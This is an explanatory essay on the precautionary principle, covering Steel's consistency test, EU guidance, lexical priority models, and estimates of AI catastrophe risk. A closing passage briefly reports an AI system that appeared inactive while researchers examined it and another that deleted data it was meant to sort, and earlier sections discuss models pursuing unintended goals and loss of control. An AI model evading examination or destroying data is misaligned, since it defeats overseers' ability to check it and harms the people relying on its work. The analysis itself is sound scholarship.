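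The range also puts a ceiling on what a precaution should cost. Without a premium for secondary effects, a precaution costing more than $600 billion would not be worthwhile even at the highest chance in the range. A cost-sensitive principle should reject it, though strict maximin would not. Spending close to $600 billion would still be very cautious, because the true chance might be 1 in a million. If experts can't put any upper limit on the chance of disaster, the range gives no useful ceiling, and regulators need another way to set one.

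## What do proportionality and consistency require?

Daniel Steel's precautionary principle rules out any precaution whose own dangers meet the same conditions for harm and evidence as the activity it is supposed to prevent. This requirement, which Steel calls consistency, limits precautions without using probabilities or a spending cap. It is the core of his answer to the paralysis objection, which holds that strong precaution forbids every option.

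### The parts of Steel's principle

Steel starts from what he calls the Meta-Precautionary Principle, the principle that uncertainty should not be an excuse for failing to act against serious environmental threats. It excludes any decision rule that lets scientific uncertainty prevent regulators from acting. For example, it excludes a rule that allows a precaution only after somebody has shown that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, because nobody can show that without probabilities. The principle limits how a regulator can decide, but it doesn't determine whether to allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water.

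Steel defines a version of the precautionary principle as any rule that combines a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a precaution. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, quotes one that Steel favours: if an activity can lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism, people should phase it out or significantly restrict it. Other versions may suit other cases, but Steel rejects Hartzell-Nichols's view that there are simply many precautionary principles, because they must share something that makes them all precautionary.

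The last part is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should be as aggressive as the threat is plausible and severe. Earlier writers had used this idea to point out that precautions don't have to be bans. Steel thinks that is true but doesn't answer the paralysis objection, since a mild precaution can have dangerous side effects too. He therefore divides proportionality into two more exact requirements:

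- **Consistency:** the version that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that a version can consistently recommend, people should prefer the less costly.

Other defenders of precaution had tried to set the side effects aside. The philosopher Per Sandin gave the example of doctors who prescribe antibiotics to surgical patients. He argued that in this context the drug is a precaution only against infection, so the danger of breeding resistant bacteria doesn't produce a contradiction. Steel replies that there is no good reason to decide in a context that leaves out a plausible and significant harm. Some philosophers appealed instead to the common view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel points out that this doesn't help the case for regulation, because enacting a regulation is also an action that may cause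 harm.

### The climate example

Steel applies his requirements to climate change, using catastrophe as the harm condition and a plausible mechanism as the knowledge condition. Unchecked warming could severely harm many millions of people, which he thinks can reasonably count as a catastrophe. Scientists also understand how greenhouse gases cause warming. So the version of the principle that Boyer quotes recommends phasing out or significantly restricting emissions.

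Consistency requires applying the same version of the principle to the precaution itself. Steel uses estimates that an effective carbon tax would reduce world GDP by 1% to 3.5% by 2050. If the world economy grows by 2% a year, it would reach any given size six months to two years later than without the tax. That cost is large but not catastrophic, and Steel sees little basis for the claim that such a tax would cause an economic catastrophe. The version therefore doesn't recommend against the tax, so the tax passes the consistency test.

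The tax would fail the consistency requirement if a bare possibility of catastrophe were enough to justify precaution. Someone could imagine the tax causing a depression that brings down governments and leads to a world war. That version of the principle would then recommend against both the emissions and the tax, which is the kind of paralysis Sunstein described. Requiring a plausible mechanism removes the objection to the tax but not the objection to the emissions.

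Some climate policies would still fail. An immediate worldwide ban on fossil fuels would stop most of the tractors, trucks and fertiliser plants that the food supply depends on, which could plausibly cause mass starvation. Efficiency helps choose among the policies that pass. If a carbon tax and detailed rules for each industry would cut emissions equally, governments should choose whichever costs less. But uncertainty about which is cheaper doesn't justify continuing to postpone both, since the meta-principle also applies to comparisons of cost.

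Consistency therefore sets a rough limit on how burdensome a precaution can be. Sunstein imagined two remedies for global warming. One, a fund to which each nation pays $2 million, would easily fall within that limit. The other, halving living standards worldwide, would probably exceed it, because poverty on that scale could kill many millions of people.

This ceiling is very high, though. If the only effective measure cost a tenth of the world's income without causing a catastrophe, it would pass both tests, because the efficiency test compares precautions with each other and not with doing nothing. Steel separates what the principle recommends in a situation from whether people should follow it there, so a government could still reject the measure as too expensive, but it would need reasons from outside the principle.

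Sometimes no version of the precautionary principle can justify a precaution. Steel mentions preemptive war as a possible case, using the 2003 US invasion of Iraq as an example. A supporter might have argued that Iraq could help terrorists carry out a catastrophic attack. But war can also lead to catastrophe. If the evidence for that danger is at least as good, it meets any standard of evidence that the terrorist threat meets, so the principle also counts against the war. The principle might still support a less dangerous precaution, such as weapons inspections.

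### What the European Commission means by consistency

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) also asks for proportionality and consistency, but it uses both words differently. The Commission wanted to guide the use of the principle in the European Union and to stop governments from using it as a disguise for protectionism. Its guidelines apply when officials have identified a potentially dangerous effect and scientists can't determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Any measure they take should then meet several separate requirements:

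- **Proportionality:** the measure should fit the level of protection that the authorities have chosen.
- **Non-discrimination:** comparable situations should get the same treatment, and different situations different treatment, unless there are objective grounds for an exception.
- **Consistency:** the measure should be similar in scope and nature to earlier measures in equivalent areas where all the scientific data are available.
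- **Examination of costs and benefits:** officials should compare acting with not acting, in both the short and the long term.
- **Review:** officials should re-examine the measure as the science develops, and keep it while the evidence is incomplete and the risk still seems too high.

The Commission's consistency requires a measure to match earlier ones, while Steel's requires that it not threaten the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. A measure can meet one requirement without the other. Suppose officials ban a new pesticide that may be killing bees, having already banned a similar one that certainly did. The ban is consistent in the Commission's sense. But if the new pesticide were the only defence against a wheat disease, the ban might plausibly lead to famine and so fail Steel's test.

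The Commission leaves governments to decide how much risk is acceptable, so whether a measure is proportional depends on a political choice. The Commission warns that a total ban won't always be proportional, but says it is sometimes the only possible response.

The examination of costs and benefits goes further than Steel's efficiency requirement because it includes the option of not acting. Officials would have to ask whether a measure that cost a tenth of the world's income was worth taking at all. Besides economic costs and benefits, the examination covers whether a measure would work and whether the public would accept it. The Commission also refers to European case law under which protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations.

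The Commission doesn't adopt strong precaution as a general rule. According to the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex, *The precautionary principle*, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, unless it is a medicine, pesticide or food additive. Officials can put the burden of proof on other producers as part of a precautionary measure, but only case by case.

### Can people adjust the version until it passes?

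Steel's principle is flexible, but he uses a procedure to limit people's freedom to pick whichever version justifies the precaution they already want. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people first choose a safety target and define the harm condition as a failure to meet it. They then choose the least stringent knowledge condition that they can apply consistently, because demanding more evidence would delay action for no good reason.

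This procedure requires some way to grade evidence without probabilities. Steel refuses to adopt a fixed standard of evidence, and he treats scientific uncertainty as a matter of degree. As Boyer reports, he defines it as the lack of a model whose predictions are empirically well confirmed for the task. A simple scale for a threat might have four grades:

1. The threat is a bare possibility.
2. There is a scientifically plausible mechanism.
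3. There is a mechanism, and similar activities have caused similar harm.
4. A well-confirmed model predicts the harm.

These grades only rank the evidence, so nobody has to say how much more likely a threat at grade 3 is than one at grade 2. If the threat from an activity has grade 3 and the threat from the precaution has grade 1, a knowledge condition of grade 2 or 3 would count against the activity but not the precaution. Steel's procedure selects grade 2 because it is the less stringent of the two.

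If the precaution's threat also had grade 3, no knowledge condition would work, because any condition low enough to count against the activity would count against the precaution too. So with a fixed harm condition, a precaution can pass only if the evidence that it would cause a catastrophe is weaker than the evidence that the activity would, no matter how we adjust the knowledge condition.

The scale also exposes two weaknesses. First, severity makes no difference above the harm threshold. A precaution that carries a grade 2 threat of killing everyone could pass as a response to an activity that carries a grade 3 threat of killing 10 million people, because both outcomes count as catastrophes. Second, people may disagree on the ranking. For example, it isn't obvious whether doctors seeing workers fall ill without knowing why is better evidence than engineers describing a plausible mechanism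 for an accident that has never happened.

The harm condition leaves even more room for adjustment. Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, bioethics and normative justification*, argues that very different versions of the principle can all recommend proportional precautions, while differing greatly in how much they require people to give up. A regulator that aims to prevent any accident that kills 1,000 people will restrict far more than one that worries only about accidents that kill 10 million. Steel's requirements don't determine which target is right. Munthe thinks that choosing one requires an ethical theory of risk, which Steel deliberately avoids relying on.

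Munthe also disputes the claim in Steel's book that the consistency test would eliminate versions of the principle that ban everything. He argues that the test only prevents such a version from justifying any particular precaution. The version could remain valid without ever applying, like a rule against needlessly torturing unicorns. Munthe would add a separate requirement that an acceptable principle must not systematically ban all options, which Steel treats as a misunderstanding of consistency. Munthe seems to be right about the definition, but this may not matter much in practice, because anyone who follows Steel's procedure will choose a version they can apply consistently.

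Steel relies on history rather than an ethical theory. He argues that governments have often responded to serious environmental problems after long and harmful delays, but have rarely rushed into unnecessary regulation that did serious harm. He thinks precaution would correct this imbalance. Munthe objects that Steel hasn't shown that the delays were errors worth correcting, since that judgement also depends on ethics.

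Boyer finds much of the book convincing but thinks the history supports a narrower principle than the one Steel uses. Steel's cases concern public policy on catastrophic threats to health or the environment that have a plausible mechanism. But Steel also discusses preemptive war and a person's decision to ride a motorcycle without a helmet.

AI resembles what Steel considers the typical case for precaution, in which an influential party stands to gain soon and the harm is uncertain or distant. That is some reason to expect governments to act too late, but the delays in his historical examples were in environmental policy, so the pattern may not hold for AI.

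Laws may also be too crude for this kind of adjustment. In a commentary on Jonathan Birch's proposal to extend the precautionary principle to animal sentience, the philosopher Colin Klein follows Steel in treating the principle as a norm about other norms. He expects the resulting laws to be coarser than people would hope.

### Testing a ban on frontier training

A precautionary principle could require governments to ban any activity that might possibly kill at least 10 million people. This version would ban all frontier training, which easily meets the condition because a new model might help someone create a deadly virus, or its developers might lose control of it.

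But a ban might also kill 10 million people. Governments could go to war over suspected secret training, training could move to hidden sites run by less careful developers, or the world could lack a medicine that AI would have helped to discover. The same version of the principle therefore recommends against the ban, so the ban fails the consistency test. This shows only that such a weak standard of evidence can't justify banning frontier training, not that the training is acceptable.

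Raising the knowledge condition to require a plausible mechanism for harm could change the result. Suppose scientists accept a plausible mechanism by which training could cause catastrophe, such as a model that pursues goals its developers didn't intend and that nobody can stop. The ban would then pass the test if its own dangers were merely possible, with no plausible mechanism for them.

Whether a ban on training frontier AI models would itself pass a precautionary test for catastrophic harm depends partly on how governments would enforce it. If all the countries able to train such models agreed to the ban and accepted inspections, it might pass, because it is hard to describe a convincing path from that ban to a world war. If one nuclear power enforced the ban by bombing another's data centres, the path to a world war would be short, and the ban would fail.

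Lost benefits are harder to deal with. About 60 million people die every year. If medical advances would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, and a ban delayed the advances by two years, 12 million people would die who could have lived, which is above the threshold of 10 million. A supporter of the ban could reply that nobody has shown a plausible mechanism for advances on that scale, or that failing to cure a disease is different from causing deaths. The second reply doesn't fit well with Steel's own argument that governments can't ignore the harmful side effects of a regulation.

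The supporter could also change the harm condition to human extinction. Delayed medicines would then no longer count against the ban, and perhaps a war wouldn't either. But to argue against training, the supporter would need a plausible mechanism for extinction, which is harder to establish than one for 10 million deaths.

If the knowledge condition also required that similar activities had already killed people on this scale, this version of the principle would no longer recommend a ban, because no AI model has done so. The table shows the results for a threshold of 10 million deaths.

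| Knowledge condition | Does training meet it? | Does a ban meet it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare possibility | Yes | Yes | The ban fails the consistency test |
| Plausible mechanism | Yes, by assumption | Depends on enforcement and on whether lost benefits count | Some bans may pass |
| Mechanism and precedent | No | No | The version doesn't recommend a ban |

Steel's procedure would favour the middle row if a ban could pass there. Waiting for a precedent would mean waiting for a catastrophe, and the meta-principle is meant to prevent that kind of delay.

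A ban that passed would still have to meet the efficiency requirement. Governments might instead allow training only under outside inspection, with the power to stop a run that looked dangerous. If this met the same safety target at a lower cost, it would be the better precaution. But it would meet the target only if the inspectors could recognise the danger in time.

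## Can catastrophe be given absolute priority without contradiction?

Steel's consistency test removes one kind of contradiction, in which a principle both recommends a precaution and recommends against it. But according to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, the philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that nobody can reasonably apply any version of the precautionary principle to decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He thought the principle was defensible only as a rule about what to believe, under which people would consider every expert's view and prefer false alarms to missed dangers.

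Peterson argues that precautionary rules conflict with other things people expect of a sensible decision, such as a willingness to make trade-offs. One response is to refuse the trade-offs and give avoiding catastrophe absolute priority.

### Choices that go in circles

Most defenders of precaution would accept a small enough increase in the chance of catastrophe for a large enough benefit. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, expresses this as a weak trade-off condition, under which at least some noticeable increase in the chance of catastrophe is worth accepting for a good enough improvement in the chances of ordinary goods. His example is AI research, which most people support for promised benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses, even though many scholars have warned that it could end in catastrophe.

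Peterson's version of the principle allows such trade-offs when the difference in the probability of catastrophe is small. It favours the safer of two options only if the other is "sufficiently" more likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose "sufficiently" means by at least one percentage point, and a company can make a product in four ways.

| Design | Chance of catastrophe | Ordinary benefit |
|---|---|---|
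| A | 1.0% | 10 |
| B | 1.4% | 20 |
| C | 1.8% | 30 |
| D | 2.2% | 40 |

If an extra benefit of 10 is worth an extra 0.4 points of danger, B is better than A, C is better than B, and D is better than C. But D is 1.2 points more dangerous than A, so under the principle A is better than D. Whichever design the company picks, another one is better. This violates transitivity, the requirement that if D is better than C and C is better than A, then D is better than A. A company with these preferences might pay a little for each switch, from A to B to C to D and back to A, and end up with the same design and less money.

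For Stefánsson's proof to apply, people have to be able to say which outcomes are more likely than others, but they don't need numerical probabilities. The problem can therefore arise even when the science is very uncertain, though not under complete ignorance, when nobody can make those comparisons.

A fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe would avoid the circle but cause a different problem. Suppose the limit is 1%, and each of three pesticides has an independent 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe. Regulators who assessed them one at a time would approve all three for the sake of better harvests. But the combined chance is about 1.2%, so they would reject the three if they assessed them as a set. Stefánsson concludes that regulators would have to assess every chemical they will ever review as a single set, which is impossible.

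This seems less damaging than the circle, because small dangers add up. Regulators could keep a running total and refuse any pesticide that would push it above 1%. They would then reject the third pesticide only because it came third, even if it was just as useful as the others and no more dangerous. Regulators who approved AI models one at a time would face the same difficulty.

### Can defenders refuse the trade-off?

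Steel objected to Peterson's original trade-off condition, which requires some benefit to offset the added danger exactly. People who can only sort outcomes into grades such as "good", "poor" and "catastrophic" cannot find the exact amount. Stefánsson's weaker condition avoids this objection because the benefit only has to be large enough.

Boyer (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, raised the more basic objection that catastrophes and ordinary outcomes may be incommensurable, meaning that people have no common scale on which to compare them. If so, precaution might be coherent in the cases its defenders care about most. Stewart rules out much of this defence by proving that the conflict remains even if many outcomes are incomparable and people can't say which of many events is more likely. The conflict requires only one pair of options in which people are allowed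 to accept the one that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe, because the principle always forbids that option.

The contradiction is direct enough to show defenders of precaution what they can give up, which is the assumption that any such pair exists. Steel told Stefánsson that he reads the results as a list of standard assumptions that a defender of precaution must reject. Stefánsson considers a ban on all such trade-offs too implausible to deserve serious discussion, but a model by Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches shows that it is at least consistent.

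### The lexical model

Lexical priority means ranking one aim so far above another that no amount of the second outweighs any of the first. The name comes from the way dictionaries order words, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Bartha and DesRoches published their lexical model of precaution in 2021, and Steel and Bartha developed it further in 2023. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets it out with two functions:

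- **u₁** is −1 if an outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't.
- **u₂** measures the ordinary costs and benefits of the outcome.

The expected value of an option A on each function is the sum over all the possible states of the world, s₁ to sₙ, where p(sᵢ | A) is the probability of a state if people choose A:

EU₁(A) = Σ p(sᵢ | A) × u₁(A, sᵢ)

EU₂(A) = Σ p(sᵢ | A) × u₂(A, sᵢ)

Giving catastrophe absolute priority means choosing option B over option A if EU₁(B) is higher than EU₁(A), or if the two are equal and EU₂(B) is higher than EU₂(A). EU₁ is the negative of the probability of catastrophe and EU₂ is expected ordinary value, so ordinary value counts only when both options are equally likely to end in catastrophe.

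| Option | Chance of catastrophe | EU₁ | EU₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | −0.010 | 100 |
| B | 0.9% | −0.009 | 1 |

B ranks above A in the model, and would still do so if A's ordinary value were a billion. If both options had a 1.0% chance of catastrophe, A would rank higher.

Every option has a fixed place in the ranking, so the preferences can't be circular. A is the best of the four product designs. The model also ranks a smaller chance of catastrophe above a larger one, which it couldn't do if it treated ruin as infinitely bad, as Taleb and colleagues do. It can therefore guide a choice between a dangerous activity and a dangerous precaution, whereas strong precaution forbids both.

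Absolute priority need not mean spending everything on preventing catastrophes. Steel and Bartha's rule minimises the long-run chance of catastrophe, and a society that neglected its schools and hospitals could become less able to protect itself.

The lexical model keeps every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne 2023) explains continuity as the requirement that, for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the one in the middle. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of catastrophe is worth taking for a large enough gain, whereas the lexical model rules out any such chance, however small, if a safer option is available. When none of the outcomes is catastrophic, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility.

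### Using the model without exact probabilities

Narrowed principles are meant for threats whose probability nobody can assign. Bartha and DesRoches argue that a formula containing probabilities can still support such a principle, because people often don't need to know the figures. If one option could cause a catastrophe and the other certainly couldn't, the second has the lower chance of catastrophe whatever the exact probability. Bartha and DesRoches also extend the model to imprecise probabilities and to purely qualitative comparisons, somewhat like those in Steel's theory.

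The first step requires only a ranking of the options by danger. If the chance of catastrophe is between 0.5% and 1% for one option and between 2% and 5% for another, the first option is better wherever the true figures lie within those ranges. But if the ranges were 0.5% to 3% and 1% to 2%, people wouldn't know which option was safer, and the rule as stated would give no clear answer.

Another problem is that ordinary costs count only when two options are equally dangerous, which will hardly ever happen with precise probabilities. Sorting the probabilities into broad grades, such as "low" and "high", would produce more ties and give costs a larger role. But the choice could then depend entirely on which side of a line between two grades an option falls.

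Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne also extend the model to allow several ranks of catastrophe. Extinction could come first, the deaths of 10 million people second and ordinary value third. This would fix a weakness in Steel's test, which treats all outcomes above the harm threshold alike. The ranks depend on people's judgements. Some might consider detaining an unconvicted suspect a catastrophe that nothing could justify, while others would accept it to prevent a terrorist attack.

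### Where does catastrophe begin?

The lexical model requires a harm threshold above which an outcome counts as catastrophic. Stefánsson argues that any such threshold leads to one of three unattractive results: a trivial difference becomes decisive, people can choose in circles, or no option is permissible.

He illustrates it with a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose 5,000 patients needing intensive care would count as a catastrophe. All the health experts agree that there would be at most 4,999 without a lockdown, and the government decides that the economic gain from staying open is worth it. Then a fringe expert predicts 5,000. Everyone trusts this expert least, but the prediction might be right. If a lockdown would rule out that outcome, the lexical model now requires one, and no economic gain could justify staying open.

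A defender could say that 5,000 is special because hospitals have only 4,999 intensive care beds, so doctors would have to turn someone away. Stefánsson accepts that this would be tragic, but one more patient without a bed seems too small a difference to turn an acceptable gamble into one that nothing could justify. Each of the 5,000 patients would have, on average, a 1-in-5,000 chance of going without intensive care. Treating each death as a catastrophe would avoid the arbitrary number, but governments could then never accept even a slightly higher chance of a single death for any ordinary benefit.

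The threshold could instead be vague, as it is for baldness. Losing one hair never makes someone bald, but losing enough of them does. Suppose 3,000 patients are clearly not a catastrophe and 7,000 clearly are, and a government can choose among 4,001 policies, each allowing one more patient than the one before and bringing a larger economic gain. If one extra patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, each policy can be better than the previous one. But the first policy is better than the last, because no gain can justify a clear catastrophe, so the ranking is again circular.

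The government could instead treat it as indeterminate which of two neighbouring policies in the middle of the sequence is better. It can still go round the circle if it may then choose either, and it is paralysed if it may choose neither. It could avoid the circle in practice by sticking to its earlier decisions, but Stefánsson thinks the ranking of public policies should depend on the policies themselves, not on the government's earlier choices.

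Laws often set sharp thresholds, and some AI laws define a catastrophe by the number of deaths. A driver just over the speed limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, yet nobody finds it paradoxical to fine only the first, because the fine is modest. The objection to a sharp harm threshold is strongest when crossing it gives a threat priority over everything else, and much weaker when crossing it only triggers an inspection or a duty to write a safety plan.

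### Extinction and very small probabilities

Human extinction may escape this problem. Stefánsson allows that the difference between humanity dying out and almost dying out may be one of kind, not degree. If so, nobody has to choose how many deaths count as a catastrophe. He notes the possible objection that extinction may matter only because of its effect on how many people will ever live, which is a matter of degree. A permanent loss of human control over AI would be harder to classify than extinction, because people can lose some control without losing all of it.

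But a second version of the trilemma applies even to extinction, because probabilities also come in degrees. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, a few critics feared it would create a black hole and end humanity. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, concluded there was no danger, since nature had already produced similar collisions many times. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead but could not have been 100% certain that the collider was safe. If abandoning the experiment carried no risk of extinction, the lexical model would have required CERN to abandon it, however small the risk of going ahead and however valuable the physics.

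Even if every option carries some chance of extinction, the model still ranks the option with the smallest chance first. When extinction is the only catastrophe that counts, this amounts to "maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-trillion difference in the chance of extinction amounts to less than a hundredth of an expected death. It would still outweigh a medicine certain to save 10 million lives, because any harm short of extinction counts as ordinary.

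The natural remedy is to ignore chances of catastrophe below some cut-off, perhaps one in a billion. But one more dissenting scientist could then push CERN's estimate from just below the cut-off to just above it, and the experiment would go from permissible to forbidden, whatever its benefits. Making the cut-off vague makes the preferences circular again. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government a series of increases in GDP, each with a slightly higher chance of extinction. Each offer looks better than the last until the chance is clearly too high to ignore, and that offer is worse than the first.

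He considers this version of the trilemma less troubling than the first, because anyone attracted to absolute priority should expect it. Still, it means that a developer of frontier AI could not satisfy the lexical model just by showing that the chance of extinction was tiny. People would also need to have agreed on how small a chance can be ignored.

### When absolute priority is a good approximation

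Bartha and DesRoches also offer a pragmatic defence that doesn't require believing that any chance of catastrophe really outweighs every possible benefit. In some high-stakes decisions, people know too little about the values and probabilities to calculate expected utility. In others, catastrophe may outweigh everything else within the realistic range of figures, even if it wouldn't for more extreme ones. Steel and Bartha argue that the lexical model can be a good enough approximation in such cases, and may lead to better decisions than a model that requires precise probabilities.

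The earlier example shows when the approximation works. The options differed by 0.1 percentage points in their chance of catastrophe and by 99 in ordinary value. Dividing 99 by 0.001 gives 99,000, so an ordinary expected-value calculation also favours the safer option if the catastrophe would be worse than a loss of 99,000. People who are confident of that can choose the safer option without knowing whether the loss would be a million or a billion. But if the chances differed by only one in a trillion, the catastrophe would have to be worse than a loss of 99 trillion for the calculation to favour the safer option.

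Stefánsson largely accepts this defence. His examples rely on unrealistically exact predictions, and he agrees that the model may work better than its rivals in many important decisions. For AI, however, the benefits may also be enormous, so people can't assume that the danger outweighs them. They need at least a rough idea of how much a precaution would reduce the chance of catastrophe, and very uncertain science may not provide one.

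### Trade-offs first, precaution second

Stewart suggests reversing the order. People with a range of probabilities would first keep only the options that have the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. They would then apply gamma-maximin to those options, choosing the one whose lowest expected value across the range is highest.

Suppose a product would bring benefits of 100 but has a 0.1% to 5% chance of causing a disaster that costs 10,000. Safeguards would cost 40 and cut that chance by 99%.

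| Option | Expected value if the chance is 0.1% | Expected value if the chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 90 | −400 |
| Release with safeguards | 59.9 | 55 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

If the disaster counts as a catastrophe, the lexical model ranks never releasing the product highest, because that is the only option with no chance of disaster. Under Stewart's rule, people would discard that option first, because releasing with safeguards is better at every probability in the range. They would then choose to release with safeguards, because the lowest expected value of doing so is 55, compared with −400 for releasing without them.

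The reversed order can still support a ban. If the disaster meant a loss of 1,000,000, releasing with safeguards would have an expected value of −440 at the top of the range. Never releasing would then pass the first step and be chosen at the second.

Stewart doesn't claim that his order is the only reasonable one. Strong supporters of precaution may prefer to put catastrophe first, and other people may object to any strict order because they would give up some benefits for a vast gain in safety and some safety for a vast benefit. He knows of no precise and coherent version of that view. His own rule also requires more information than the lexical one, because people have to estimate how bad the disaster would be and put limits on its probability. Under the lexical rule, they often need to know only which option is more likely to cause it.

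## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be assigned?

Which of these rules people can use for AI depends on what they can know about the chance of a catastrophe.

Disputes about the probability of an AI catastrophe often confuse three questions: whether anyone can state a number, whether any evidence supports that number, and, if not, whether anyone can at least defend a range. Sunstein doubts that evidence supports such estimates. Frequentists, who work from past frequencies, have none to use. Bayesians, who start from degrees of belief and update them on evidence, can give an answer, but he doesn't see what they would base it on.

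### Anyone can state a number

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25%. The estimates don't all refer to the same outcome, since some people count only extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave a figure of 10% to 20%, but also said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

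In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Human researchers' answers to the same question in 2023 varied about five times as much.

The models' agreement is not good evidence that 10% is right, because their estimates were probably not independent. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating their training data, which include published polls of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

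### What the surveys measured

The usual reference point is the 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures. A regulator who used the mean would treat the threat as about three times as likely as one who used the median.

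Newer studies use different samples, outcomes and deadlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's answers to nearly the same question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026, in which AI experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress.

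| Study | Who answered | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 researcher survey | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%; middle 90% from 0% to 70% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | People who chose to attend | Almost the same | Mean 50.5% before the event |
| Saeri and colleagues | Experts from a panel of 272 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030, from dangerous AI capabilities | Mean 21.5% |
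| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity by 2030 | Median 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid progress |

The average estimate depends heavily on who is asked. The Harvard audience's average was three times the researchers', probably in part because people who worry about AI are more likely to attend an event about its dangers.

The last two rows both have a deadline of 2030, but the results differ by a factor of more than 20 even if progress is rapid. Much of this difference probably comes from the harm threshold. At $6 million per statistical life, a million deaths amount to $6 trillion, which is 60 times the financial loss that also counted as catastrophic in the Delphi study. An expert who expected one very expensive cyberattack and no mass deaths could reasonably have given a high probability. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that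 their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the 21.5%. This interval describes uncertainty about the average opinion of experts like these and does not bound the probability itself. With ten times as many experts, it would shrink to about a third of its width, even if all of them were guessing. The study describes its figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

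The experts' forecasts for later years also depend heavily on how fast AI improves. For a catastrophe by 2100, the median forecast was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Combining these into a single figure requires assigning a probability to each speed of progress, which experts also disagree about.

### Do the numbers have any evidence behind them?

The most detailed criticism of these estimates is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

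One way to assign a probability is to count how often similar events have happened. Insurers can estimate a driver's chance of an accident because they have records of many similar drivers. Nobody has records of similar cases for AI. People have used the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither provides much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

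Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, although no human has seen a very large one hit the earth. Astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls as asteroid size increases, so they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

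The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts spent months exchanging arguments with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting things like elections and wars. The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasons and found the same kind of speculation as everybody else's, with no quantitative models behind it.

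Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's track record can't be used to tell whether they exaggerate very small risks, though a good record is normally a reason to trust one forecaster over another. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Each would have to make around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another, for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better. So even an outstanding record on elections wouldn't show whether a forecaster who gives AI extinction a 1% chance should have said one in a million.

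They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to study it. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the error is. Unreliable estimates can also be too low, and a regulator who rejected them all would have no more reason to assume the danger was negligible than to assume it was large.

Their conclusion is about public policy. They don't object to companies using such forecasts privately, but they think that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't provide one. They give limits on the open release of AI models as an example of a policy that would need such a justification.

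### Can people estimate the parts?

The law professor Matthew Tokson disagrees, arguing in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that people can divide the scenario into three parts, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the results. The parts are that people build extremely capable AI, that they fail to align it with human goals, and that it drives humanity to extinction or something close to it. Each part has some precedent. AI already outperforms people in many narrow areas. One system, meant to sort data quickly, deleted the data instead, and another learned to appear inactive when researchers were examining it. Humans and invasive species have wiped out many other species.

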